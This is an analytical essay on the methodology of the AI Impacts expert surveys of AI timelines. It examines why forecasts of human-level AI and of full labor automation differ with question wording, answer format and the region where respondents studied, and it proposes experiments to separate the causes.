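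So respondents would have to think it likely that something will wreck scientific research within a decade. Nothing else in the survey suggests they are that pessimistic. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent in 2023 put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Disruption to science is a much broader category, but if respondents gave it a 20% chance within 20 years, the mean answer for FAOL would fall only from 34.7% to about 28%, still more than twice the actual figure. The condition may therefore explain a small part of the gap, if respondents noticed it.

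### The questions about particular jobs

Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimate dates for the automation of four particular occupations and of one that they expect to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples may change people's overall expectations.

A psychological theory predicts a change in this direction. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that an event seems more probable when its description spells out, or "unpacks", the particular ways it could happen. For example, people give a lower estimate for deaths from natural causes than the total they reach when they estimate heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately.

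FAOL has not arrived by a given date if even one occupation cannot yet be automated. Naming a surgeon, an AI researcher and a job of the respondent's own choice breaks that outcome into concrete cases, which should make it seem more likely and lead respondents to give later dates for FAOL. The HLMI question has no such list, so respondents may not think of the particular tasks that could delay HLMI. However, the theory concerns how people describe events, and extending it to examples in earlier questions is a guess.

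The examples could also change how respondents picture the technology. Suppose someone gives each of ten difficult occupations a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. If automating each one is a separate engineering problem, the chance that all ten are solved by then is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If one general system would master either all ten or none, the chance stays at 90%. The phrase "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a single general system, whereas going through a list of jobs suggests a series of separate problems. This would explain why the same person could give different answers without being careless, but nobody seems to have checked what respondents had in mind.

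The 2016 answers show that the questions about the last job cannot fully explain the gap. Respondents estimated when AI researchers would be automated before they were asked about the last job. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 50% point for that occupation was 109 years away for respondents with a first degree from Asia and 124 years away for those with one from North America. The same groups expected machines to be better at every task in 30 and 74 years, respectively. So most of the delay among respondents educated in Asia, and a good part of it among those educated in North America, was present before the last-job question.

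Not all occupations received late dates, though. The Asian-educated group expected surgeons' work to be automatable in 31 years and the North American-educated group in 41. These forecasts are much closer to the groups' HLMI forecasts, and the North American one is earlier than that group's HLMI date. The word "occupation" alone evidently doesn't add decades to a forecast. Respondents seem to have had particular doubts about automating research, the job they know best, and may have thought about it in more detail than the other jobs.

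The Asian-educated respondents' answers are also inconsistent within the block. Their aggregate forecast reached 50% for FAOL after 104 years, five years earlier than for AI researchers, even though full automation includes AI researchers. Curve fitting or skipped questions could produce a difference this small, but it is another reason to treat dates a century away as rough impressions.

The gap was already 77 years in 2016, and it cannot have arisen mainly because respondents had just read a list of simple tasks, such as folding laundry, that made HLMI seem easy. The HLMI question came near the start of that questionnaire, and the narrow tasks came near the end.

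None of this shows which date is the better forecast. If examples make people overlook how general a future AI system could be, the FAOL date is too late. If the examples instead remind people of difficulties they would otherwise ignore, the HLMI date is too early.

### Adoption and physical work

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues mention two possible misreadings of the questions, based on their experience testing them. The journal version leaves both out and says only that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the authors do.

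One possible explanation is that respondents thought about when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption". "Full automation of labor" sounds more like a state of the economy than a technical achievement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a specialist review, misreads it that way, so busy respondents surely can too.

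But adoption would have to be extremely slow to explain the whole 69-year gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that people would have to have AI that can do everything better than they can and leave it unused for several generations. Laws and professional rules could protect some jobs for that long. In most industries, however, a firm that kept its human staff would face competitors with lower costs and better products, at least some of them in countries with different rules.

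The dates for individual occupations don't fit this reading well either. In 2016 the predicted wait for truck drivers to be automated was between 10 and 13 years in all three main regions. If respondents had been thinking about replacing whole fleets and arranging licensing and insurance, they would probably have given longer waits. They may have switched to thinking about adoption when they reached the question about all labor, but then the word "occupation" didn't cause the switch.

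The other misreading is that respondents included physical work when they thought about occupations but only mental work when they thought about tasks. A machine that can do only mental work might then meet their idea of HLMI, while FAOL would also require robots that can lay bricks. The word "intelligence" in HLMI makes this misreading plausible.

The answers about which jobs would be automated last count strongly against the idea that respondents dated FAOL late because of manual work. Grace and colleagues sorted these answers into the job families of O\*NET. The largest group was computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), followed by life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Construction, repair and factory work did not make the top five. If manual work explained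 the late dates, plumbers and electricians should have been common answers. Some of the healthcare jobs require skilled hands, but the two largest families consist mostly of desk or laboratory work.

The forecasts for specific tasks support the same conclusion. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, seven years sooner than their forecast for HLMI. Other physical work may be harder, but building a robot that can wire a house would mean solving many of the problems that manual jobs pose.

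The job families fit better with the idea that respondents distinguish tasks from whole roles, especially roles like their own. Research, medicine and management all involve open-ended judgment and responsibility for results. If respondents do make this distinction, the gap is at least partly a real difference in how they understood the two events. Another possible explanation is that respondents find it hard to imagine their own profession becoming unnecessary, and so resist a question about jobs more than one about tasks. The survey results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

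### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In the existing data, three differences always occur together. Respondents who read the definition about tasks also read the condition on science and did not answer the questions about particular jobs. Those who read the definition about occupations did not read the condition but did answer the job questions. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect but would not show how much each difference contributes.

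An experiment could vary the three features independently, which gives eight versions of the questionnaire. AI Impacts has used only two of them.

| Definition | Condition on science | Questions about particular jobs first | Used in ESPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Yes | No | Yes, as the HLMI question |
| Tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tasks | No | No | No |
| Tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Occupations | Yes | No | No |
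| Occupations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occupations | No | No | No |
| Occupations | No | Yes | Yes, as the FAOL question |

The analyst would measure the effect of the definition by comparing all four versions about tasks with all four about occupations. The condition and the earlier questions would be equally common in both groups, so they could not cause a difference. The analyst could then regroup the same respondents to measure the effects of the condition and the earlier questions. If the questions about jobs caused the gap, forecasts for HLMI would move decades later when those questions came first, and forecasts for FAOL would move decades earlier without them.

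The 2023 edition had enough respondents for this experiment. It collected 1,714 HLMI answers and 774 FAOL answers, or 2,488 in total, which would give 311 for each version. Comparing one half of the sample with the other would have a sampling error of at most four percentage points either side, and the actual gap in 2051 was a little over 30 points. The experiment could also show whether the features reinforce each other, for instance if questions about jobs affect forecasts for occupations but not for tasks. The sampling error for that estimate would be up to eight points.

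Even if the definition had a strong effect, several explanations would remain possible, because misreadings about adoption, physical work and narrow tasks would all act through the definition. To separate them, researchers would need to vary the wording further. They could tell half of the respondents that a machine counts even if no employer ever uses it, or that tasks include manual work and long projects. They could also ask respondents afterwards what kind of machine they had pictured. AI Impacts already has test respondents talk aloud about what they think the questions mean, but it does this to improve the questionnaire, not to measure how common each reading is.

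Asking the same people both questions in random order would be simpler. Many would probably notice the conflict and adjust their second answer, which would show what researchers believe once they have compared the two events. Comparing only the first answers would reproduce the existing gap. But this design would not show which feature of the original questions caused the gap.

Existing data could also help a little. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers to the 2023 survey, so an analyst could check how closely each person's FAOL date follows the date they gave for the job they chose as the last to be automated. If the two dates are nearly always the same, the FAOL answer is largely a forecast for one difficult occupation. But a correlation within one block cannot show what respondents would have said if nobody had asked them about the last job.

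AI Impacts has not reported running the full experiment. It has kept almost all of its questions identical across editions to measure changes over time, but this has also left the three features confounded. According to Portfolio, the December 2024 edition still describes the reason for the gap as unclear and says that differences in definition and framing may contribute.

### Quoting one date, both dates or a pooled date

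Works that cite a date for human-level AI from the survey usually give only the earlier one. For AI Impacts, Adamczewski checked the works citing the 2024 preprint on the first two pages of Google Scholar results. More than half gave no numbers from the survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and of these, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

Seven articles are a small sample, and Google Scholar does not list results at random. Still, if authors who quote one date were equally likely to choose either, the chance that all six would choose HLMI is 1 in 64. They may have had reasons other than drama for choosing it. HLMI comes first in the abstract, had more than twice as many respondents, and sounds more like what people usually mean by human-level AI. But the choice is odd in two of the six articles, which are about the economics of advanced AI, because a forecast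 about labor would seem at least as relevant there.

Adamczewski's solution is the pooled forecast, which reaches 50% probability in 2073. He argues that the two definitions describe practically the same event and that most readers will remember a single number regardless of what the authors report. If the authors don't provide one, he expects readers to pick the date that suits their preconceptions.

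He also considers the objection that a pooled forecast misrepresents expert opinion, which may be "undefined or unstable" if it changes so much with the wording. He answers that all science combines things that are partly alike and partly different. AI Impacts has always combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though they differ systematically, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should reject that too. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and he wants the separate results to remain available.

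The comparison with answer formats is weaker than it looks. Respondents give points on the same curve in both formats, so the formats are logically equivalent by construction, whereas automating all tasks and automating all occupations may not be equivalent. If respondents understood them as two different events, a date pooled from both questions does not forecast either one.

Even if the two events are the same, averaging the answers is reliable only when their errors roughly cancel. One wording may give nearly accurate reports of what researchers believe while the other distorts them, and then the average is worse than the better of the two. The equal weights are also arbitrary. If AI Impacts added a second question about tasks and weighted all three questions equally, the pooled date would move earlier even if no researcher changed their mind.

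Another result of the survey suggests that the HLMI forecast matches respondents' views of their field better than the FAOL forecast does. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level after 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for FAOL. However, the projection ignores any acceleration, and human-level performance in one area is much easier to achieve than either HLMI or FAOL.

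Separate dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are more useful for comparing groups than a pooled date. Surveys of engineers or professional forecasters normally ask about something closer to one of these events than to the other, and a pooled forecast of 2073 for "all tasks or occupations" matches neither event.

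## The gap between asking for a year and asking for a probability

Even a separate date for HLMI or FAOL averages answers to two question formats. Half of the respondents entered numbers of years (the fixed-probabilities format) and half entered percentages (the fixed-years format), and the two groups gave markedly different forecasts.

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one format to avoid confusion, so nobody answered the same question both ways. The survey therefore measures the difference between two groups and can't show how much any one researcher's answer would change with the format.

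### The size of the gap

The table shows when the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% in each format. The 2022 waiting times come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and the 2023 ones from Grace and colleagues.

| ESPAI edition | 50% year, fixed probabilities | 50% year, fixed years | Waiting times in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2051 | 2068 | 29 and 46 | 1.6 |
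| 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 and 34 | 2.0 |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. In 2023, about 857 people answered the HLMI question in each format. Those asked for probabilities gave HLMI an average 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the combined curve for those asked for years had already passed 50% at 17 years. The groups therefore differ by more than 15 percentage points at 20 years, and random assignment alone would rarely produce a difference above five.

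The gap was 17 years in both editions, but the ratio between the two waiting times rose because both fell. Two editions are too few to show whether the fixed-years format adds a set number of years to the wait or multiplies it. The 2022 dates also come from only about 230 people per format, so each could easily be off by several years.

In 2016 the effect was apparently smaller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression of the logarithm of each person's wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and region. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format is −0.34, which makes waits about 71% as long as in the fixed-years format. The standard error is 0.17, so the waits could plausibly be anywhere from half as long to almost the same. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which defined the event more loosely, the figure was 57%. The 2016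 paper gives the fixed dates as 10, 25 and 50 years, but Grace and colleagues trace the 40-year date for HLMI to earlier editions of the survey, so the 2016 questions may not have matched the later ones exactly.

If the results from the two formats had the same relation to the combined figure in December 2024 as in 2023, the 18-year wait that Portfolio reports would be a blend of roughly 13 and 26 years.

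These differences matter when someone compares ESPAI with another poll. According to the 2016 paper, recent surveys of human-level AI at that time had used fixed probabilities. Surveys of that kind should be compared with ESPAI's 2023 figure of 2040, and polls that ask for percentages should be compared with 2057. If either kind is compared with the published date of 2047 instead, a community that agreed exactly with ESPAI's respondents could appear to expect HLMI seven years sooner or ten years later than they do, depending on how its pollster asked.

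The change in researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is much better supported. The forecast wait for HLMI fell by 12 years in both formats. Grace and colleagues also compared the raw answers of people who gave years in the two editions. After trimming the extremes, they found that the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). Since the event, the condition and the format were the same, this is good evidence that researchers' expectations changed.

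### The gap in a single job

The effect also appears in raw answers, before any curves are fitted, and in questions narrower than HLMI. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski illustrates it with the answers about one occupation, retail salesperson.

In the fixed-years format, where respondents typed percentages, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do this job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents typed years, about 85% answered that the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

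The gap persists at the 90% level. Fixed-years respondents gave a median chance of 90% by 2073. More than 85% of those asked for the year by which they would be 90% sure named a year before 2073.

Opinions also varied widely within a format. The middle half of the answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%. A reader could learn little from one such answer about whether the respondent was unusually doubtful or had merely been shown the fixed-years screen.

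### Crossing the two gaps

The 2023 survey randomized the format and the choice between tasks and occupations separately, so it contains all four combinations. The table gives the median raw answers from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
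| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The gap between tasks and occupations appears within each format, so the format cannot be its cause. Among respondents who typed percentages, the median probability was 50% for HLMI within 40 years but only 10% for FAOL within 50 years. Their median for FAOL within 40 years could have been at most 10%, so the mismatch in the last dates makes the gap look smaller than it is.

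The reverse explanation also fails, because each gap exists without the other. Among people who saw only the HLMI question, the 50% point is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. For FAOL, people who typed years gave a median of 40 years for a 10% chance, while those who typed percentages reached 10% only at 50 years.

They may still interact. For HLMI, the fixed-years format doubles the wait both for a 10% chance (from 5 years to 10) and for a 50% chance (from 20 to 40). For FAOL, it lengthens the wait for a 10% chance by only a quarter, from 40 years to 50. Respondents like round numbers, so the medians are too coarse to measure the interaction precisely. But they suggest that no single factor converts answers from one format to the other, so halving every fixed-years wait will often give the wrong result.

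Question order could contribute to an interaction. Fixed-years respondents enter fifteen percentages before they reach FAOL, three for each of five occupations. Automation of all occupations can't be more likely than automation of the hardest of the five, so a respondent who has already given that job a small chance has to give FAOL one at least as small. The HLMI question doesn't follow a series of questions about occupations.

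The extreme corners of the table show how far apart answers can be when two questions differ in both respects. ESPAI put the questions to randomly chosen parts of one population. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how long it will take before machines have an even chance of doing every task, and 10% when they were asked for the chance that every occupation will be automatable within 50 years. If one pollster got the first answer from engineers and another got the second from economists, a newspaper would probably report that economists are far more skeptical than engineers, although the questions alone could explain the difference.

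### Why the answers might differ

The two formats are logically equivalent, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents did not treat them as equivalent in any of its forecasting questions or pilot studies. Several habits of judgment could produce the gap, and the medians fit some of them better than others.

#### The offered dates

A respondent who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take the dates as a hint about when a sensible person expects HLMI. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. Anchoring could easily push forecasts later for things that researchers expect soon. According to Grace and colleagues, most of the 39 narrow tasks in the 2023 survey had a better than even chance of being feasible within ten years, so for those tasks every date on the fixed-years screen lay beyond the expected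 date.

For FAOL, however, the same hint should pull forecasts earlier, because people who typed years put the 50% point 70 years away, and the latest date on the fixed-years screen was 50 years away. If the dates shown attracted the answers, the fixed-years group should have given FAOL a substantial chance within 50 years. The group's median was 10%, so its forecasts were later, not earlier.

Anchoring on the present would fit the results better. Respondents asked for a year may count forward from today and stop at the first date that seems defensible. Similarly, those asked for a probability may start from zero, because HLMI does not exist yet, and raise the figure until it seems defensible. If both groups stop too soon, their dates will be too early and their probabilities too low. This predicts the observed direction of the gap for HLMI, FAOL and retail sales. It would also mean that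 researchers' considered beliefs lie between the answers from the two formats, which is the most favorable case for averaging them. But this explanation is a conjecture that fits an already known result, and it needs to be tested separately.

#### The middle of the scale

People who feel unsure often choose a percentage near 50%. This would raise low probabilities and lower high ones, so a forecast in the fixed-years format would look flatter than the belief behind it.

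The HLMI answer for 40 years fits this pattern. Its median is 50%, whereas the other group's medians pass 50% after 20 years and reach 90% after 50. The answer for 10 years does not fit. The fixed-years median is only 10%, which the other group reaches after five years, and a pull toward the middle should have raised the fixed-years answer. The FAOL medians of 0%, 2% and 10% are also far from the middle. The habit may therefore delay the upper part of the HLMI curve, but something else must be lowering the early probabilities.

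#### The presumption that the event will happen

Asking when an event will be 90% likely implies that it will be 90% likely at some point. Respondents who think it may never happen can type "never", but the question asks them for a date. In the fixed-years format, they can express the same doubt by giving a lower percentage for every year.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist. If it is possible at all, she thinks the chance of still being without it halves every 20 years. Her probability of HLMI within t years is then

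F(t) = 0.7 · (1 − 2^(−t/20))

In the fixed-years format she answers 21%, 35% and 53%. In the other format, her honest answers would be about 4 years, 36 years and "never". But if she accepts the presumption and answers as though HLMI were bound to come, she gives 3, 20 and 66 years, so her wait for a 50% chance falls from 36 years to 20.

Her fixed-years answers are close to the averages in the 2023 data, which were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%. The match is partly luck, since 30% is an arbitrary choice. But the example shows that a moderate doubt would be enough to produce a nearly twofold gap if people express it in one format and drop it in the other. For FAOL, the doubt would have to be larger. The medians of those who typed years imply a roughly 20% chance within 50 years, twice what the fixed-years group gave, so respondents would have to think there is about a 50% chance that some occupation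 can never be automated.

The raw averages show that very few respondents answered "never". Since "never" counts as 100 million years, a single such answer among 857 would raise the mean above 100,000 years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, so no answer to that question was recorded as "never". For a 90% chance the mean was about 457,000 years, which about four "never" answers would produce. Either hardly any AI researchers doubt that HLMI will eventually exist, or those who do still give a number of years, as the question invites them to. The fixed-years answers don't show which is true, because they cover only the next 40 years.

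#### Three boxes as shares of a whole

A few respondents seem to have misread the fixed-years screen. The analysts removed answers that added up to 100% from seven respondents who had elsewhere given probabilities that fell over time. These people may have been dividing 100% among three periods instead of stating the chance of HLMI by each date, which would understate the later probabilities and make the forecast date later.

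Seven is a small number, but the analysts checked only people who had already made a visible mistake. Someone who entered 10%, 30% and 60% believing they were shares would have gone unnoticed, because the same figures also fit a rising curve. Even so, the misreading cannot be the main cause of the gap, since the medians for FAOL add up to only 12%.

#### Telling the explanations apart

Small changes to the questionnaire would test most of these ideas. To measure how much the offered dates affect answers, AI Impacts could show half of the fixed-years respondents 10, 20 and 40 years and the other half 20, 80 and 200. Both groups would answer for 20 years, and any difference between those answers would come from the other dates offered. With the 2023 sample, each group would have about 430 people, and the comparison would have a sampling error of less than seven percentage points.

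Researchers could test the presumption by first asking every survey respondent for the chance that HLMI will ever exist. If the gap between formats then shrank, unstated doubts would have caused part of it. The existing data may already contain clues, because the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire includes an optional box for comments on how the respondent interpreted the question.

### Which format is closer to the truth

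Grace and colleagues write that they give both formats equal weight because they do not know whether one is more accurate. The 2016 paper took the same position after consulting the forecasting literature and finding documented differences between the formats but no clear guidance on which to prefer.

Neither may be very accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question move the answers a long way, even the average answer to one version is a poor guide. They cite an extreme case from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI, meaning threats on the scale of human extinction. Different ways of asking produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Graduates who saw example odds of unlikely events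 gave much lower estimates.

AI researchers have more practice with numbers, which Grace and colleagues think may partly protect them from this effect. Most researchers also don't consider HLMI within 20 years extremely unlikely, so their answers have less room to fall by a factor of a million. The result is relevant here mainly as a warning that a percentage typed into an empty box can depend heavily on what the respondent has to compare it with.

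Experiments on ordinary quantities offer a little support for asking about fixed values, the equivalent of fixed years. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people describe their uncertainty about continuous quantities using both fixed values and fixed probabilities. Fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage, including in accuracy and in how often the answers formed a properly rising curve. The advantage in forming rising curves should carry over to AI forecasts, because it concerns whether people can use the format without contradicting themselves. The accuracy advantage is less certain to carry over, because an ordinary quantity has some value, whereas HLMI may never arrive. A slight advantage is also too small to settle which of two forecasts is right when one is twice as long as the other.

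Question format can also affect a different error, overconfidence. In *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found that people looked much more overconfident when they had to give a range of values for a quantity than when they judged how likely an answer was to be correct. The fixed-probabilities format resembles giving a range, since the 10% and 90% dates form an interval that should contain the true date 80% of the time. If the finding also applies to timeline surveys, those intervals are too narrow.

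However, narrow intervals would not explain the format gap. Someone who reports too narrow a range gives a 10% date that is too late and a 90% date that is too early, but their 50% date need not shift. In the HLMI answers, the fixed-years group's dates are twice as far away at both 10% and 50%, so its curve is the other group's curve stretched in time. The research on overconfidence is a reason to distrust the tails of fixed-probabilities forecasts, but it doesn't show which format gives the better midpoint.

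Researchers' later forecasts provide weak evidence in the other direction. In 2022 the fixed-years group dated HLMI to 2068 and the fixed-probabilities group to 2051. A year later, respondents to both formats gave dates earlier than 2068, and the combined forecast was 2047. If the newer forecasts are better informed, 2051 was the better 2022 estimate. But the new respondents may have overreacted to an eventful year that included the release of GPT-4, and later forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

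#### Scoring forecasts that have come due

Events are a better test of the forecasts than opinion. The 2016 respondents answered in May and June of that year, so their first ten-year period ended in mid-2026. An analyst can now compare their forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, with what machines could do by then.

Judges who had not seen the forecasts would first decide whether each task was feasible by that date. The 2023 survey's definition would serve: a task counts as feasible if a lab with top-level resources that decided to automate it would need less than a year. The fixed-years respondents have already stated a probability for the date, and the analyst can read one off the fitted curve for everyone else. Each forecast p then receives a Brier score:

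(p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the task was feasible in time and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so a difference in average scores would come from the format and not from respondents' skill.

The average score could still mislead, since it partly depends on which format suits the pace of AI progress in that decade. Suppose the fixed-years group says 50% for every task and the other group's curves imply 90%. The fixed-years group scores 0.25 on every task. The other group scores 0.01 on each task that was feasible in time and 0.81 on each that was not, so its average score is better if more than 70% of the tasks were feasible in time. Neither group would have shown any ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The tasks are also not independent, because one general advance in machine learning can make a dozen of them feasible at once.

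The analyst should also check how well the answers from each format predict the order in which tasks become feasible. Shifting all the dates by the same amount doesn't change that order, so a format that yields earlier dates would not score better just because progress was fast that decade.

The 2016 sample is small for this purpose. Some tasks had only 24 respondents, or about 12 per format. The 2023 edition collected around 250 estimates for each task, but its first fixed date is October 2033. Until then, any probability for the fixed-years group comes from the part of the fitted curve before its first data point, so a bad score could be due to the curve rather than the respondents' answers. Answers in the fixed-probabilities format are easier to check early. As respondents' 10% and 50% dates pass, an analyst can count how many tasks became feasible by those dates.

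A question format that clearly works better for narrow tasks might not work better for HLMI or FAOL. Asking for a 90% date assumes that the probability will eventually reach 90%. Few researchers can doubt this for a task such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant. But a researcher who thinks some occupations may never be automatable may reject the assumption for FAOL, and a test on laundry cannot show how much the question distorts that person's answer.

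## Differences among AI researchers who answered the same questions

A gap between two groups is much less likely to come from the questionnaire if both answered the same edition of ESPAI than if they answered different surveys. The best-documented gap of this kind is between researchers who took their first degree in Asia and those who took it in North America.

### The regional gap from 2016 to 2023

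In 2016, the Asian-educated group expected HLMI in 30 years and the North American-educated group expected it in 74. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a similar gap between the two countries with the most respondents. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The groups are based on where people studied as undergraduates, and many in the Asian group had since moved to other continents, so the figures do not compare people working in Asia with people working in North America.

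Grace and colleagues found that the Asian-educated group expected HLMI significantly sooner than the North American-educated group in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 11-year gap they give for 2023 can't be compared directly with the 44-year gap in 2016 to show how much the difference changed. The 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, while the 2016 figure compares it with North America alone, the region with the latest predicted dates.

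The regression in the 2016 paper can be used to roughly estimate the 2016 gap between Asian respondents and those from all other regions. The estimated waiting times of North American respondents were 2.9 times those of Asian respondents, and those of European respondents were 1.7 times as long. The few respondents from the Middle East and elsewhere gave slightly earlier dates than the Asian group. Averaging these figures on a log scale, weighted by each region's share of respondents, gives a waiting time for respondents outside Asia of about 1.9 times the Asian one.

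Two published numbers give a range for the 2023 ratio. The whole sample's wait was 24 years, and the Asian wait was 11 years shorter than everyone else's. The whole sample's 50% year must lie between those of the two groups, so the Asian wait was between 13 and 24 years and everyone else's was between 24 and 35. The ratio of everyone else's wait to the Asian wait was therefore between 1.5 (35 years against 24) and 1.8 (24 against 13), ignoring the roughly 6% of respondents whose region is unknown.

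| Survey | Event | Published gap | Compared with | Ratio to the Asian wait, North America | Ratio to the Asian wait, all other regions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI | 44 years | North America | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence (2019 definition) | "49% shorter" (correctly 39%) | North America | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | HLMI | 11 years | All other regions | Not given | 1.5 to 1.8 |

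The 2019 estimate in the last column assumes equal numbers of respondents from Europe and North America and ignores the small remainder.

Two changes explain most of the fall from 44 years to 11. If the 2016 comparison had been with all other regions, the gap would have been about 27 years (30 against 57). The average wait for HLMI then fell from 45 years to 24, which would by itself shrink a 27-year gap to about 14. Only the remaining three years could reflect a real convergence between the regions, and the 2016 estimate is far too imprecise to detect a change that small. The 95% interval for its North American ratio alone runs from 1.9 to 4.3.

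The 2019 ratio for North America is also lower than the 2.9 from the 2016 regression. The two estimates are 1.8 standard errors apart on a log scale, so chance could explain the difference. The 2019 survey also asked about an easier event.

Being younger or less established does not seem to explain why the Asian-educated respondents' forecasts differed from the others'. The 2016 regression adjusts for gender, seniority, citation count and answer format, and its North American ratio is, if anything, higher than the 2.5 from the unadjusted forecasts. Neither this regression nor the 2019 one adjusts for branch of AI, so differences in field could still explain the gap.

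Where researchers studied is also an imperfect guide to where they come from. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that it is wrong for up to 20% of people. Such errors make a gap between people of different origins look smaller than it is. If a fifth of each group really belonged in the other, the log of the ratio would shrink to 60% of its true value, and a measured ratio of 1.6 would correspond to a true one of about 2.3. Claims about where researchers studied, rather than where they come from, don't need this correction.

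A shift in respondents' regional mix could make the field's forecast appear to change, but the effect here is small. Among respondents whose region is known, the Asian-educated share rose from 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. With an 11-year gap between the groups' forecasts, that increase would bring the aggregate date forward by less than a year.

### The 2019 regression

Zhang and colleagues ran three regressions on the same 289 respondents. The first used the demographic variables of gender, years since the first degree, and region of study. The second used work background, including citations, type of employer, and familiarity with AI safety. The third combined these variables with the answer format and how good or bad respondents expected the impact of human-level machine intelligence to be.

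The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A negative coefficient means a shorter wait, and a coefficient about twice its standard error is significant at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | Demographics only | Work background only | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities format | – | – | −0.570 (0.195) |
| First degree in Asia, against North America | −0.472 (0.229) | – | −0.495 (0.230) |
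| First degree in Europe, against North America | −0.207 (0.273) | – | −0.160 (0.264) |
| Years since first degree | −0.089 (0.077) | – | −0.070 (0.087) |
| Log of citation count | – | 0.046 (0.106) | 0.084 (0.113) |
| Works in academia | – | 0.087 (0.174) | 0.176 (0.177) |
| No data on familiarity with AI safety | – | −0.532 (0.250) | −0.497 (0.258) |

The answer format does not explain the Asian gap in Zhang and colleagues' regressions. The Asian coefficient is slightly larger in the full regression than in the first, at 2.15 standard errors from zero instead of 2.06, and the published table marks it as significant in both. Their text could easily mislead readers on this point, because it says that the gap is significant in the first regression but that only the answer format is significant in the full one.

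The text may describe an earlier version of the analysis. It attributes the "49% shorter" figure to the regression with demographics only, but 49% is closer to the coefficient in the full regression (−0.495) than to the one in the demographics-only regression (−0.472). The table is more reliable because its significance stars match its coefficients and standard errors.

#### Losing significance and losing the effect

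Even if the Asian coefficient had stopped being statistically significant, the gap would not necessarily have gone away. In the last row of the table, for example, people with no data on their familiarity with AI safety gave significantly shorter waits in the second regression but not in the full one. Yet the coefficient barely changed, implying waits 59% as long as other people's in one regression and 61% as long in the other. The estimate moved from just over the significance threshold to just under it, which is a poor reason to report an effect in one case and none in the other.

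A variable explains a gap between groups if adding it to the regression moves the group coefficient most of the way to zero. This can happen when the variable differs between the groups. For example, if Asian-educated respondents were mostly junior and junior respondents gave earlier dates, adding seniority would shrink the coefficient for Asian education.

An answer format assigned at random should not have this effect, because it has no systematic connection with where people studied. If the format effect is the same in both regions, a regression that leaves the format out gives

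measured gap = true gap + b · (s₁ − s₂)

where b is the format coefficient, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of Asian-educated and North American-educated respondents who received the fixed-probabilities format. On average the two shares are equal and the last term is zero. With 80 people in each region, chance would typically make the shares differ by about 8 percentage points. Multiplied by −0.570, that shifts the regional gap by less than 5%. To produce the whole gap of −0.472, the shares would have to differ by 83 points.

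#### Comparing the two effects

In the full regression, question format and region have similar effects. The ratio is 1.8 for fixed years compared with fixed probabilities (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6) and 1.6 for North America compared with Asia (95% interval just over 1.0 to 2.6). The difference between the two coefficients is only a quarter of its standard error, so the 2019 data do not show that format matters more than region.

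The order was clearer in 2016, when the region where a respondent had studied mattered more than how AI Impacts asked the question. The North American ratio was 2.9 and the format ratio was 1.4.

As Zhang and colleagues caution, none of these results remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They refer to Holm's method, which, with 16 coefficients in the full regression, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/16, or about 0.0031. The p-value for the format works out to roughly 0.0035, just above that threshold, and the p-value for the Asian gap to about 0.03, well above it.

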